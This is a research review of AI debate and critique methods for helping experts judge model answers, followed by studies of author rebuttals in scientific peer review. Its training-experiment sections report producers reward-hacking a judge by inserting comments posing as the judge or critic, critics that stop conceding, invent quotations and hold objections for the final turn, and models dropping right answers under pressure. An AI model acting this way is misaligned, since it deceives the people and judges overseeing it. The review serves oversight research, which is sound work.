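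The critic's stance reduced false rejections as much as the defence did, probably because the critic approved nearly all the right answers and explained why. The stance also led to fewer false acceptances than the defence did. Once the judge had the stance, the producer's explanation added little. This suggests that, for an expert, a second model's independent account of why an answer works can replace much of the producer's own.

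The defence had less overall effect on code, where it changed many rulings in each direction but moved the error rate by at most about two points. On mathematics it lowered macro-F1 for all three judges, by 6.8 to 10.6 points. The June rewrite attributes the drop to false agreement, which consultancy produced far more often than debate or the answer alone.

For gpt-oss on mathematics, debate scored 6.4 points higher than consultancy only because it avoided the harm of an unopposed defence. The judge did just as well with the answer alone (75.0) as after a full debate (74.6), yet the June rewrite counts debate's lead over consultancy as a success.

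### Giving way to a reply

The debaters in these experiments could not change position, so they could never admit a mistake, which is the most useful reply a producer could make. A reliable concession would save an expert considerable time. *Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) provides some evidence about how far to trust concessions and how the layout of a dispute affects an AI judge.

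The study used multiple-choice questions on which two models disagreed, and the first model was right on about half of them. In one condition, the first model gave its answer and then received the other model's full reasoning as a follow-up message from a user. In another, it saw both answers together and chose the one it judged better. The arguments were the same in both conditions.

Averaged over eight models, the first model switched 56.1% of the time after the follow-up and 43.6% of the time when it compared the answers side by side. Every model except GPT-4o mini was more likely to switch after a follow-up. Llama 3.3 70B was among the most affected, switching 86.0% of the time after the follow-up and 56.5% of the time in the side-by-side comparison.

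The extra switching made the models less accurate. After a follow-up, they abandoned 45% of their right answers and 66% of their wrong ones. In the side-by-side comparison, they abandoned about 31% of the right answers and 56% of the wrong ones. If half the original answers were right, a model that switched after a follow-up would have been wrong originally only about 60% of the time. So an expert who sees a producer concede should still check the point, especially if the critic is usually reliable on easy questions but less so on hard ones.

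The tone of the challenge mattered more than its content. When the follow-up was "The answer should be" followed by an option, with no reasons, models switched 84.5% of the time and gave up 76% of their right answers. When a neutral message contained only the other answer, they switched 24.1% of the time. Kim and Khashabi tested models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may switch less easily.

In this experiment, the model that ruled had also written one of the answers, unlike an independent adjudicator. The result is therefore better evidence of how a producer will respond to a critic than of how an expert will respond to a producer. Still, the danger for an AI adjudicator is easy to reduce by having the model read the critique and the rebuttal together in a fresh conversation, rather than rule first and reconsider after receiving the rebuttal. Kim and Khashabi recommend a similar approach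 for getting a model to correct an error. Nobody has tested whether human experts also give way more readily to a reply that arrives after they have ruled, but a study could include both formats with little extra work.

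## Models trained to win the exchange

*When does debate help a weak judge?* found in its openings-only tests that removing the speeches barely changed the rulings, but the models had no training in debate. The tests therefore can't show whether models would write better answers and fairer critiques after training in which these get replies. This limitation matters because Irving and colleagues intended debate as a way to train models.

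### What a reply should deter

In this kind of training, a model attempts a task many times and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned reward. Suppose a judge who reads only the producer's answer accepts 95% of right answers and 85% of convincing wrong ones. A right answer is then only 10 percentage points more likely to be accepted than a bluff, and bluffing may be easier. If a critic exposes many of the bluffs, the judge might accept 90% of right answers and 40% of convincing wrong ones. The gap is then 50 points, so training should push the producer towards solving the problem.

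The argument that replies deter false objections is weaker. Suppose a false objection to a right answer convinces the judge 30% of the time without a reply from the producer, and 5% of the time with one. When one side's gain is the other's loss, a critic that admits the answer is right gets almost no reward, so even a 5% chance is worth taking. If the answer is wrong, a true objection is more likely than a false one to convince the judge despite the reply. Replies should therefore steer critics towards real errors where there are any, but they won't stop critics objecting to right answers unless critics also receive a penalty for refuted objections.

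Letting the producer reply may also reduce the pressure on it not to bluff, since a producer that has bluffed gets a second chance to convince the judge.

### Training with and without a critic

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of debate training at Google DeepMind. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, an AI judge decides how much reward each answer earns. Reward hacking is when the model being trained learns to exploit the judge's mistakes, so its reward rises while its work gets worse.

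One model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class played both producer and critic, with different instructions for each role. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed the same throughout. The tasks were mathematics problems like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. The producer wrote a solution, and the critic wrote a critique of at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. The judge then voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. The producer's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's was the remaining share. In the main experiment, the producer never replied to the critic.

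For comparison, the researchers trained the model with the judge but no critic. They also trained it directly on the right answers, which shows roughly how well it could do with perfect feedback. The table gives accuracy on problems the model had not trained on.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy | After the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Judge who reads the answer | 72.6% | Declined |
| Judge who reads the answer and the critique | 74.7% | Held steady |
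| The right answers | 77.3% | Levelled off |

Adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap to perfect feedback, but the gap was small, so the gain was only two points. (Kenton and colleagues put the chance that debate really had the higher peak at 99.9%, and acknowledge that this is overconfident because they counted several answers to the same problem as independent.)

The period after the peak matters more, because where right answers are unavailable, nobody can tell when accuracy has started to fall and training should stop. Without a critic, the producer learned to insert comments written as if they came from the judge or the critic. These appeared in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all of them by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the producer didn't develop these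 habits, though it still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

Part of this stability may come from slower learning. The debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the model, and used only half of each batch to train the producer's solutions. A model that learns more slowly takes longer to find a judge's weaknesses. But when Kenton and colleagues pitted slightly earlier and later versions of the two players against each other, neither player improved consistently after about 40% of training. This suggests the debate runs had stabilized and were not just learning more slowly.

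Just telling the producer to expect criticism doesn't seem to have helped. Its instructions warned that an opponent would look for any possible error, but it still hacked the judge in the runs without a critic. Those runs apparently used the same instructions, since the producer impersonated a critic who wasn't there. Instructions also had little lasting effect in another test, where the researchers told the producer to give wrong answers but training brought its accuracy back to about the usual peak.

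### Critics that stopped conceding

The critic became less honest during training. Early on, it often conceded that an answer was right, but by the end it rarely did, even when instructed to confirm correct solutions. Some of its objections were to steps the producer had skipped. Others were quibbles about the wording of the problem, such as whether a number had to be real or could be complex. These quibbles rarely won a majority of the judge's votes, but they sometimes won a few, and the critic scored higher with a few votes than with none.

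Brown-Cohen and Kenton defend this arrangement in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a post with the same title as the paper. After training, developers would keep only the producer's first answer and discard the rest of the exchange. Both writers compare the critic to a highly motivated defence attorney, and accept that it may lie as long as the producer's answers improve. They were less happy that it used bold type and capital letters and insisted that solutions contained a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw". In early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques, the judge sided with it on almost every problem, and accuracy collapsed. Adding a limit prevented this but may also have kept the critic from explaining subtle errors.

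An expert could benefit from a producer trained this way without reading any critique or rebuttal. The trained critic would be much less useful. If the producer were right 74.7% of the time and the critic objected to every answer, the objections would carry no information, and an expert who ignored them and accepted every answer would be as accurate as the producer. Rejecting the answers with unconvincing rebuttals would improve on that only if rebuttals failed to convince at least three times as often for wrong answers as for right ones.

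Training a critic to be both honest and persuasive proved difficult. In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues used known answers to reward the critic for leading the judge to the correct verdict. The critic improved slowly, although in another run the same model learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well. The judge may have been too hard to persuade, or its votes too erratic for the critic to learn from. A critic may therefore fail to pass on to the judge some of what it has learned.

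It is also unclear how much the critic's training contributes. In preliminary runs, critics that didn't learn alongside the producer gave no improvement over the judge alone. But Kenton and colleagues cite another 2026 experiment, which imitated training by selecting the best of many attempts. In that experiment, critiques improved accuracy, but optimising the critic added little.

### When the producer can answer back

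Kenton and colleagues also trained models with a rebuttal, which the producer wrote after the critique. In preliminary runs with the ordinary judge, adding the rebuttal showed no advantage. The researchers then weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning before it ruled and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words, so that it could hardly solve the problems itself. With the weakened judge, the rebuttal kept rulings accurate for longer, and the producer nearly matched the accuracy it had achieved with the ordinary judge and no rebuttal.

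When the producer could reply, the judge paid more attention to the mathematical details, perhaps because two conflicting accounts of the same step gave it a reason to look at the step itself. The benefit doesn't seem to have come from deterring the critic. With the weakened judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution and falsely claimed that the producer had misread the problem, and it wrote much the same kind of critique when the producer could reply. The rebuttals were hardly better, with capital letters and accusations against the critic.

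An expert with no time to solve the problem is in some ways closer to the weakened judge than to the ordinary one, so the result is mildly encouraging for rebuttals. But an expert can do things the weakened judge could not, such as searching the solution to check whether the critic made up a quotation.

Kenton and colleagues describe a concurrent project on easier mathematics problems in which the producer's accuracy rose while the critic exploited the judge with spurious critiques. In the longest version, the producer replied to the critique and the critic then had the final turn. The critic learned to call the solution correct at first and attack it at the end, when the producer could no longer respond. The judge rejected more and more right answers, but the producer kept improving, presumably because a right answer still had a better chance of being accepted than a wrong one.

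Such a critic would avoid even a penalty for refuted objections, because nobody gets to answer its last one. Simultaneous final statements, or a rule against new objections in the last turn, would prevent this. Neither change would stop the kind of rhetoric that swayed people in the detective debates.

### What debaters learn to write

Earlier training experiments used reading-comprehension questions and assigned each debater an answer to defend. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, researchers at New York University trained a small Llama 3 model to argue about stories that the judge couldn't read. As the model got better at winning debates, the judge's accuracy rose by four percentage points. Training a consultant to persuade the same judge brought no such improvement.

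After training, the debater quoted nearly twice as many words from the story as before. The consultant quoted less, though that change was barely significant, and 98% of the quoted material in its second speech repeated its first. The researchers suggest that having an opponent gives a model more reason to find evidence, because an unsupported claim looks weaker beside a well-supported one.

The replies themselves added little. Judges were right 77% of the time with debate and 75% with double consultancy, which leaves out refutation. They were as accurate with one-round debates, which have no replies, as with two-round debates. In the group's earlier single-round experiments, judges also became more accurate as the models improved, but the same happened with models that had learned to argue without an opponent. The prospect of an opponent may therefore improve what a model writes even if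 the judge gains almost nothing from reading the rebuttals.

A 2026 experiment used images instead of words. The judge, a small neural network, had to identify an image from four of its 36 squares. A consultant that could see the whole image named its subject and chose the four squares. As the researchers made the consultant better at finding squares that would convince the judge, it named the subject correctly less often, because some misleading squares were more convincing than honest ones. Across six sets of images, accuracy was 3 to 23 points lower with the strongest consultant than with the weakest. When an opponent chose half the squares, accuracy stayed roughly flat.

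But debate was barely more accurate than choosing the squares at random and averaging the judge's verdicts. When the researchers trained the judge on the kind of evidence it would see, debate also lost its clear advantage over consultancy. The opponent seems to have helped mainly by making a judge without that training harder to fool. This benefit is useful but more modest than the one in Irving and colleagues' theory, where each reply lets the judge settle harder questions.

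### An error that nobody can find

That theory also assumes that an honest critic can find the flaw in a wrong answer. Suppose a producer claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two huge primes. The producer divides the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into ten ranges and claims for each range that it contains no factor. Nine of these claims are true and one is false. Quick tests can show that a number isn't prime without finding its factors, so the critic knows that one claim is false. But to work out which one, it would have to factor the number, and no known method can do that in a reasonable time.

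The critic has to guess which of ten ranges contains the error. Nine times out of ten it challenges a true claim, which the producer can defend. If it guesses correctly, the producer divides that range into ten smaller ones and the critic has to guess again. The critic has a one in 1,000 chance of guessing correctly in all of the first three rounds. More replies don't help, because the producer can't locate the error either.

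Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, call this the obfuscated-arguments problem and use a similar example. They don't expect prime numbers to cause trouble in practice, since a judge could learn to distrust such an odd way of arguing. They were more worried by debates between people about physics questions. For every question they were studying, they believed a dishonest debater could build a long argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. The debater keeps adding plausible claims that would probably be true if the answer were right but have about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. After enough of these, the debater has several false claims to build on without knowing which they are.

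The judge can't just side with a critic who is sure there is an error somewhere, because a dishonest critic can say the same about a long argument that is entirely correct. In both cases, the judge sees a complicated argument that the producer trusts and the critic doesn't, and almost every step anyone checks is sound. Barnes and Christiano conclude that we can trust such an argument only if random checking would probably expose a flaw, either because the argument is short or because it would take many errors to make it fail.

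For example, an expert might have to judge a long proof whose conclusion contradicts a known result. The critic can point out the contradiction but can't identify the faulty step, and the producer can correctly defend every step the critic questions.

### Asking the critic for probabilities

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) removes the critic's need to find the error. The producer, or "prover", divides its claim into smaller ones, and the critic, or "estimator", estimates how likely each is to be true. The producer then picks one and judges whether the critic's estimate is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that claim until they reach one simple enough for a person to check. The producer earns reward if it is right about the direction of the critic's error and loses reward if it is wrong.

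In the prime-number example, the critic can give each of the ten claims a 90% chance of being true while being certain that one of them is false. Suppose the producer picks a claim at random and challenges the 90% as too low. If the claim is true, as it is nine times out of ten, the producer gains 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. If it is false, the producer loses 0.9. On average it gains 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. The producer therefore gains nothing on average from an error it can't locate, whereas under the original rules, not knowing where the error was would have let it win.

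But an honest producer may lose too, because a critic can cast a little doubt on every step of a correct argument, and these doubts add up if the conclusion needs all the steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require arguments to be stable. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever the probability that each supporting claim is wrong is at most ε, the probability that the conclusion is wrong is at most ρε. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. A quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, which gives ρ = 4. An argument whose conclusion depends on all ten of its steps has ρ = 10, because the errors could fall on different steps in different cases.

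Lower values of ρ make training much easier, because the number of debates needed before the reward provides a useful training signal grows roughly as ρ^*d*, where *d* is the number of times the players divide a claim. With three divisions, the drug example needs about 64 debates and the ten-step argument about 1,000.

The guarantee for honest producers also assumes that the producer knows the correct answer to every smaller claim it relies on. If its argument is unstable, the rules tend to reject it, even when it is correct. This is a problem for mathematical proofs, since one bad step can ruin them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that producers could give machine-checkable proofs of mathematical claims and use the estimates only for claims that rest on uncertain evidence. Their main theorem originally contained an error in the definition of stability, which three new co-authors found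 and corrected in a version dated July 2026.

This kind of critic would give an expert less to read. A list of probabilities shows how much doubt remains but doesn't explain the doubt as a critique would. It could still help the expert decide what evidence to request. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' software example, a reviewer who can't find a bug can often tell where bugs are likely and ask for tests there.

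The method has yet to work in practice. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train Llama models with one to eight billion parameters to act as provers and estimators on questions about long stories. The estimators' probabilities didn't become reliably more accurate, and the provers often produced smaller claims that had little to do with the original one. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what models can learn from them. Their models were small, though, and the largest needed four days for 120 rounds of training. The researchers also kept the debates short and never gave the models arguments with deliberately hidden errors, so the experiment didn't test the problem the method is meant to solve.

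## Author responses in scientific peer review

Outside AI research, experts routinely read people's replies to criticism of their work. At most large computer-science conferences, three or four reviewers independently read a paper, write criticisms and give it a score. The authors then have a set period to write a reply, called a rebuttal. The reviewers read it, usually along with one another's reviews, and may change their scores. A senior researcher, the area chair, weighs all this and recommends acceptance or rejection in a short meta-review.

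A reviewer is both the critic and the first judge of the reply, so the reply succeeds with a reviewer only if they concede something. An expert settling a dispute between two models has no criticism of their own to defend. The area chair's position is closer to that expert's, but most of the data are about reviewers' scores. Reviewers also know that authors nearly always want their paper accepted. A model's goals depend on its training, and its developers can at least tell it to concede when it is wrong.

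### How often scores change

Conference organisers disagree about whether author responses are worthwhile. In *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review*, Liu, Jecmen and colleagues (2023) quote a chair of a 2013 language-technology conference who called rebuttals "useless, except insofar as it can be cathartic to authors". They also cite a 2015 survey at a programming-languages conference, in which 96% of authors wanted the right to reply.

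Researchers can measure how author responses change review scores only where someone has kept the scores from before the responses. Gao, Eger and colleagues (*Does My Rebuttal Matter?*, 2019) had such records for ACL 2018, a language-technology conference. ICLR, a machine-learning conference, publishes its reviews but overwrites the early scores, so Huang, Huang and colleagues (*What makes a successful rebuttal in computer science conferences?*, 2023) copied the 2022 scores from its website before and after the discussion. Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues (*Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process*, 2025) did the same for 2024 and 2025. The newest figure, for the language-technology conference EMNLP, comes from Lu (*From peer review nuances to best practices*, 2026). Liu and colleagues quote the oldest figure, for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS.

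| Conference | Reviews | Score rose | Score fell | Any change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2016 | 12,154 | not given | not given | 9.8% |
| ACL 2018 | 3,870 | 6.3% | 6.4% | 12.7% |
| ICLR 2022 | 12,863 | 18.0% | 1.4% | 19.4% |
| ICLR 2024 | 26,878 | 17.4% | 1.3% | 18.7% |
| ICLR 2025 | 46,353 | 23.1% | 1.4% | 24.5% |
| EMNLP 2025 | 3,006 | not given | not given | 29.7% |

The apparent effect of author responses depends on what is counted. At ACL 2018, about 13% of scores changed. These changes involved 26.9% of papers but probably affected acceptance for only 6.6%. At ICML 2020, another machine-learning conference, 43% of reviewers updated their reviews after reading the replies, though they did not necessarily change their scores. At CHI 2020, a conference on human-computer interaction, the average score changed for 59% of the papers whose authors replied, but by half a point or more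 for only 8%.

Small score changes can matter near the cut-off. ICLR accepts roughly the top 30% of papers, and Kargaran and colleagues found that nearly 20% of the papers in that group before the discussion were no longer in it afterwards. At EMNLP, most score changes were half a point, and about two-thirds of these were at boundaries where half a point could change the recommendation.

A reviewer who leaves a score unchanged may not have considered the reply. At NeurIPS 2016, reviewers joined the discussion after the rebuttal for only 34% of reviews. At ICLR 2025, they took part in the exchange with the authors in 87% of cases where the score rose, but in only 39% where it stayed the same. An expert whose job is to settle a dispute would presumably at least read the reply, so peer review may understate how often replies can change someone's mind.

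### Why ICLR scores mostly rise

At ICLR 2022, reviewers raised 2,310 scores and lowered 179, about 13 increases for every decrease. In 2024 and 2025 together, they raised 15,394 and lowered 999. The optimistic reading is that reviewers had misunderstood many papers and authors corrected the misunderstandings.

Even so, some of the imbalance would arise because authors choose which mistakes to correct. A reviewer can be too harsh because they missed a control experiment, or too generous because they missed a flaw. The author will point out the first mistake but has no reason to mention the second. So even if every reply were truthful and reviewers never believed a bad one, scores would drift upwards, and some papers would end up further above the scores they deserved.

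ICLR authors can also revise their papers during the process. Accepted papers in 2022 averaged 5.4 revisions, compared with 3.1 for rejected ones, though some of these may date from before or after the discussion. If a reviewer asks for a missing experiment and the authors run it, the score may rise even though the criticism was correct. In a dispute between models, a revision like this would be a new answer rather than a defence of the old one, and an expert would have to check it as such.

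Huang and colleagues suggest another possibility, that social pressure makes ICLR reviewers more generous because the public will see their reviews. At ACL 2018, which did not publish its reviews, 245 scores rose and 248 fell. At another conference with private reviews, the share of favourable reviews fell slightly. Both results fit the explanation, but the three conferences differ in other ways too, and the researchers offer the explanation as speculation.

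At ICLR 2022, reviewers raised 2.8% of scores when the authors had not replied. When authors had replied, the figure works out at about 23%. The replies may not explain the whole difference, because authors with hopeless scores often give up, so the papers without replies were probably weaker to begin with. Timing also suggests that some increases had other causes. In the 2024 and 2025 data, many came within an hour of the reviews' release, when few authors could have written a serious answer but reviewers could already see one another's scores.

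### Other reviewers' scores and the quality of the reply

At ACL 2018, the scores that rose started low, going from an average of 2.65 to 3.76 on a six-point scale, while those that fell started high, going from 4.17 to 3.04. The overall average stayed at 3.17. Gao and colleagues tested whether author responses or the other reviewers' scores better explained this pattern.

The researchers built a statistical model to predict whether a reviewer would raise, lower or keep a score. Its inputs included the reviewers' scores and measures of the author's reply, such as its length, how specific, polite and convincing it was, and how closely its content matched the review. Always predicting "no change" gave a macro-F1 of 0.30. The model reached 0.34 using only the reply, 0.53 using only the reviewers' scores, and 0.54 using both.

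The gap between a reviewer's score and the average of the others had by far the most weight in predicting score changes. Its weight for predicting a rise was 1.04, while no feature of the reply reached 0.2. Replies mattered more for borderline papers, where the reply's specificity had a weight of 0.29 and the gap had a weight of 0.86. Gao and colleagues call the gap's influence conformity bias and conclude that peer pressure is the most important factor in score changes.

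This conclusion may underestimate the replies, because argument quality is much harder to measure than a score. The software that rated the replies' convincingness was trained on arguments from web debate forums. When three people compared pairs of sentences from the replies, they agreed on which was more convincing only 64% of the time, and their majority choice matched the software's 67% of the time. Such a noisy measure will make good arguments look less influential than they are. Also, only 31% of authors agreed to share their replies, and those who did may not be typical.

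Following other reviewers is not always a bias. Reviewers who learn that two competent colleagues liked a paper have some reason to wonder what they themselves missed. ACL reviewers saw the author's reply and the other reviews in the same period, so their final scores reflect both. Gao and colleagues propose hiding reviewers' reviews from one another and letting reviewers respond only to the author. This is meant to reduce conformity, but it would also make the effect of replies easier to measure.

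They also rated authors' answers to about 300 criticisms from one to ten. Strong answers averaged 90 words or word fragments, against 53 for weak ones. In the strong answers, authors cited line numbers and results, and often disagreed with the reviewer and explained why. Weak answers tended to be polite and apologetic, with authors accepting the criticism and promising to address it later. Answers that preceded a higher score also referred more often to particular lines and tables. This fits the reading-comprehension experiments, in which pointing people to the right passage helped more than the arguments did.

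Kargaran and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in their analysis of ICLR 2024 and 2025. They used GPT-4o to classify the authors' strategies for a sample of 4,000 papers. Clarifications backed by evidence were associated with higher scores (weight 0.23), while generic or vague defences were associated with unchanged scores (weight −0.29 for a rise). The reviewer's own initial score (−1.01) and the average of the other reviewers' scores (0.55) again mattered more than the authors' strategies.

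Authors would still do well to give evidence, but these figures only weakly support that advice. The two weights for strategies varied by 0.10 and 0.15 between repeated runs. Bare agreement or disagreement, with no reasons, went with higher scores almost as strongly as evidence did (0.19), and explaining details of the method went with fewer increases (−0.15). Authors who can produce evidence may also have better papers. Kargaran and colleagues describe the results as correlations rather than effects.

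### A trial of anchoring

Reviewers might also change their scores too little because they are anchored to their first judgment. This would matter for any procedure in which an expert rules on a critique and then reconsiders after a rebuttal. Liu and colleagues tested for anchoring in a randomised trial with 108 computer scientists, who all had or were studying for a doctorate and had at least one recent publication.

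Each participant spent half an hour on a video call reviewing the same invented paper about software that flags untrustworthy product listings. Its main result was in an animated figure. The 54 people in the control group saw the full animation, which showed a rating on a five-point scale improving from 2.21 to 2.63. The other 54 reviewed the paper after seeing only the first frame, which showed the rating improving from 2.21 to 2.23.

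The experimenter had told everyone the study was about new media in papers, and the review form asked for comments on animated figures. When people in the second group wrote that they had seen none, the experimenter pretended to be surprised, secretly switched the web page to the working version and asked them to reload it. They could then revise their reviews. Anyone not anchored to their first score should have scored the paper much as the control group did.

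The researchers used a fake technical fault rather than an author's reply because a reviewer might leave a score unchanged after reading a reply for reasons other than anchoring. The reply might be weak, or the reviewer might mark the authors down for having made a mistake. The fault gave everyone the same clear correction, and nobody could blame the authors for it.

| Average score | Before the correction | After the correction | Control group |
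|---|---|---|---|
| Overall, out of 10 | 5.52 | 5.91 | 6.04 |
| Evidence for the claims, out of 4 | 1.91 | 2.39 | 2.35 |

The trial found no significant anchoring on either score (p = 0.61 for both). A randomly chosen control score was about as likely to be higher than a corrected score as lower. Before the correction, the control group's evidence scores had been clearly higher (p = 0.0096), so the frozen figure had made a difference. Its effect on the overall scores was less certain (p = 0.058).

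The result for evidence is fairly reassuring, because it rules out that experts generally ignore a plain factual correction once they have committed to a score. The result for the overall score is much less conclusive. The reported variances give a 95% confidence interval of about −0.4 to 0.7 points for the remaining gap between the groups. The gap before the correction was 0.52 points, so the data are compatible with reviewers having closed none of it. By the same rough calculation, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting anchoring only if anchoring lowered overall scores by at least about 0.7 points.

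Liu and colleagues acknowledge that scores varied more than they had planned for, partly because participants came from many subfields. They also departed from their registered plan, which was to compare only the average overall scores. Among the 13 people in each group who were unsure of their reviews, corrected scores averaged 5.62 and control scores 6.15. That might mean unsure reviewers anchor more, but the groups are far too small to tell.

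Of the 54 people, 15 changed their overall score, all upwards, while 22 changed their score for evidence. The average overall score was already near the control group's, so a low rate of change, which might look like stubbornness at a real conference, doesn't by itself show that reviewers are ignoring replies.

The trial is the nearest human counterpart to the experiment in which AI models were swayed more easily by an argument that came after their answer. But the trial's participants received a fact rather than an argument, and they had no mistake to admit. They also worked in private, unobserved by colleagues or authors. A critic might resist more when a proof's author tells them they misread it. The correction was always genuine, so the trial can't show how often a misleading reply would have raised a score that should have stayed low.

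### Why a changed score may be no more accurate

None of the conference studies has an independent record of what the scores should have been, so a count of raised scores can't show how many were corrections. Suppose, as an invented example, that 15 of every 100 reviews rest on a mistaken main criticism, and that reviewers raise 18 of the 100 scores after reading the replies. If replies persuaded 80% of the mistaken reviewers and 7% of the others, they would correct 12 mistakes and talk six reviewers out of sound criticisms. The same total would result if replies persuaded 18% of both groups, but they would then correct only about three mistakes and talk 15 reviewers out of sound criticisms.

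The records rarely show which criticism the reviewer dropped. Lu points out that reviewers may change a score without updating the text of the review, which can then contain objections they no longer hold. The more detailed scores are little help. At ICLR 2025, reviewers who raised their overall score changed their soundness score only about 12% of the time. In the other cases, they may not have bothered to update it, or something other than a refuted technical objection may have changed their minds.

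Many criticisms may be impossible to check when the decision is made. Wang and colleagues sorted ten common reviewing criteria by whether anyone could settle them at that point. They judged only one, whether the paper reports everything it should, to be relatively reliable. They put technical soundness and four others in a middle group, where reviewers can find some of the evidence, and considered novelty, significance, clarity and fit with the venue impossible to verify. Rebuttals are better suited to disputes over a proof or program, because an expert with enough time can often establish who is right.

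Greater agreement among reviewers does not necessarily mean greater accuracy. At ICLR 2022, the average share of reviewer pairs on the same side of the accept/reject line rose from 61.7% to 68.7% after the discussion. At ACL 2018, it rose from 61.8% to 69.7%, although scores there did not rise on average. Gao and colleagues cite experiments on factual questions in which people who saw one another's estimates converged and became more confident, but were often less accurate than the average of independent estimates.

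### Using replies to find mistaken criticisms

Researchers have used author replies to try to identify which reviewers were wrong. Deng, Ke and colleagues (2026) built *CoCoReviewBench*, a test for AI reviewers, from 3,900 ICLR and NeurIPS papers. They wanted to compare AI reviews with human ones after removing mistaken human criticisms.

Language models split each review into separate points and matched them with the authors' answers. When an author explicitly said a point was wrong, a model used the area chair's meta-review to decide who was right. The researchers used the same method when two reviewers contradicted each other, then dropped the points judged wrong.

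By this method, 36.8% of reviews contained at least one point on which the author was right and the reviewer wrong. Disputes between reviewers exposed a mistake in only 7.6% of reviews. The first figure is high partly because a review contains nearly ten points on average. After merging duplicates, the researchers discarded only about 6% of the distinct points. Most of the disputes with authors came from misunderstandings or details the reviewer had missed, which a short reply can correct.

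However, the labels are not very reliable. Doctoral students in machine learning checked a sample of 50 papers and judged 81.4% of the labels from disputes between reviewers to be correct, but only 66.8% of those from disputes between reviewers and authors. For reviewer-author disputes, they judged 79.8% of the labels correct for accepted papers and 50.0% for rejected ones. Deng and colleagues explain that people tend to side with the reviewer when a meta-review is negative overall but doesn't discuss the disputed point.

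An area chair can reject a paper for lack of novelty even if its authors were right about a disputed equation. The meta-review gives a verdict on the paper, and the method has to infer from it whether the criticism was right. An AI judge rated how well meta-reviews covered the main disputes, and the average was 2.6 out of 5 for papers with one to four mistaken points and 2.9 for papers with more. Deng and colleagues therefore treat meta-reviews as a coarse signal.

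The labels would be especially misleading in a study of whether rebuttals help. If an author writes a persuasive but false reply and the area chair believes it, the method will record the reviewer's correct criticism as a mistake. The reply would then appear to have improved the decision. If an author instead accepts a mistaken criticism, perhaps to avoid annoying the reviewer, the method will record the criticism as correct because the author didn't dispute it. Ratings by people who never saw the replies, such as the 45 scientists in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, avoid this problem.

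### AI critiques with human decisions

The most direct evidence would come from a trial in which experts ruled on AI critiques with and without the producer's reply, but a search of research preprints found no such trial. *DIAGPaper* (2026) is one project that comes close. In it, an AI "author" contests each AI-written criticism of a paper and labels it valid, partly valid or invalid, but no expert weighs the AI author's reply against the criticism.

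Wang and colleagues included a human adjudicator in their trial on one borderline paper. An experienced area chair received the human reviews, ChatGPT's critique, and second assessments that critiqued both. The area chair found the decision neither clearly easier nor clearly harder than usual. However, the paper's authors did not reply to ChatGPT.

The closest practical example is the 2026 AAAI conference on artificial intelligence. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes how the conference gave each of 22,977 papers one clearly labelled AI review, without a score, alongside at least two human reviews. Authors whose papers passed the first round could answer all the reviews, including the AI one, before the human reviewers and chairs made their final decisions. For these papers, human experts could therefore read both an AI's critique and the authors'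 reply, although the authors were people rather than models.

The conference also surveyed participants. On a scale from −2 to 2, they rated the AI reviews 0.67 points higher than human ones for identifying technical errors, but thought the AI reviews were somewhat more likely to contain technical errors. Only 13.8% of the reviewers and chairs who responded said the AI review had changed their view of the paper, while 55.6% said it had not.

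We can learn little about the authors' replies from these answers. Authors could reply on every paper that reached the second round, so there was no group without replies for comparison. The survey also went out at the same time as the reviews, at the start of the reply period for those papers, so many people may have answered it before there was any reply to read.
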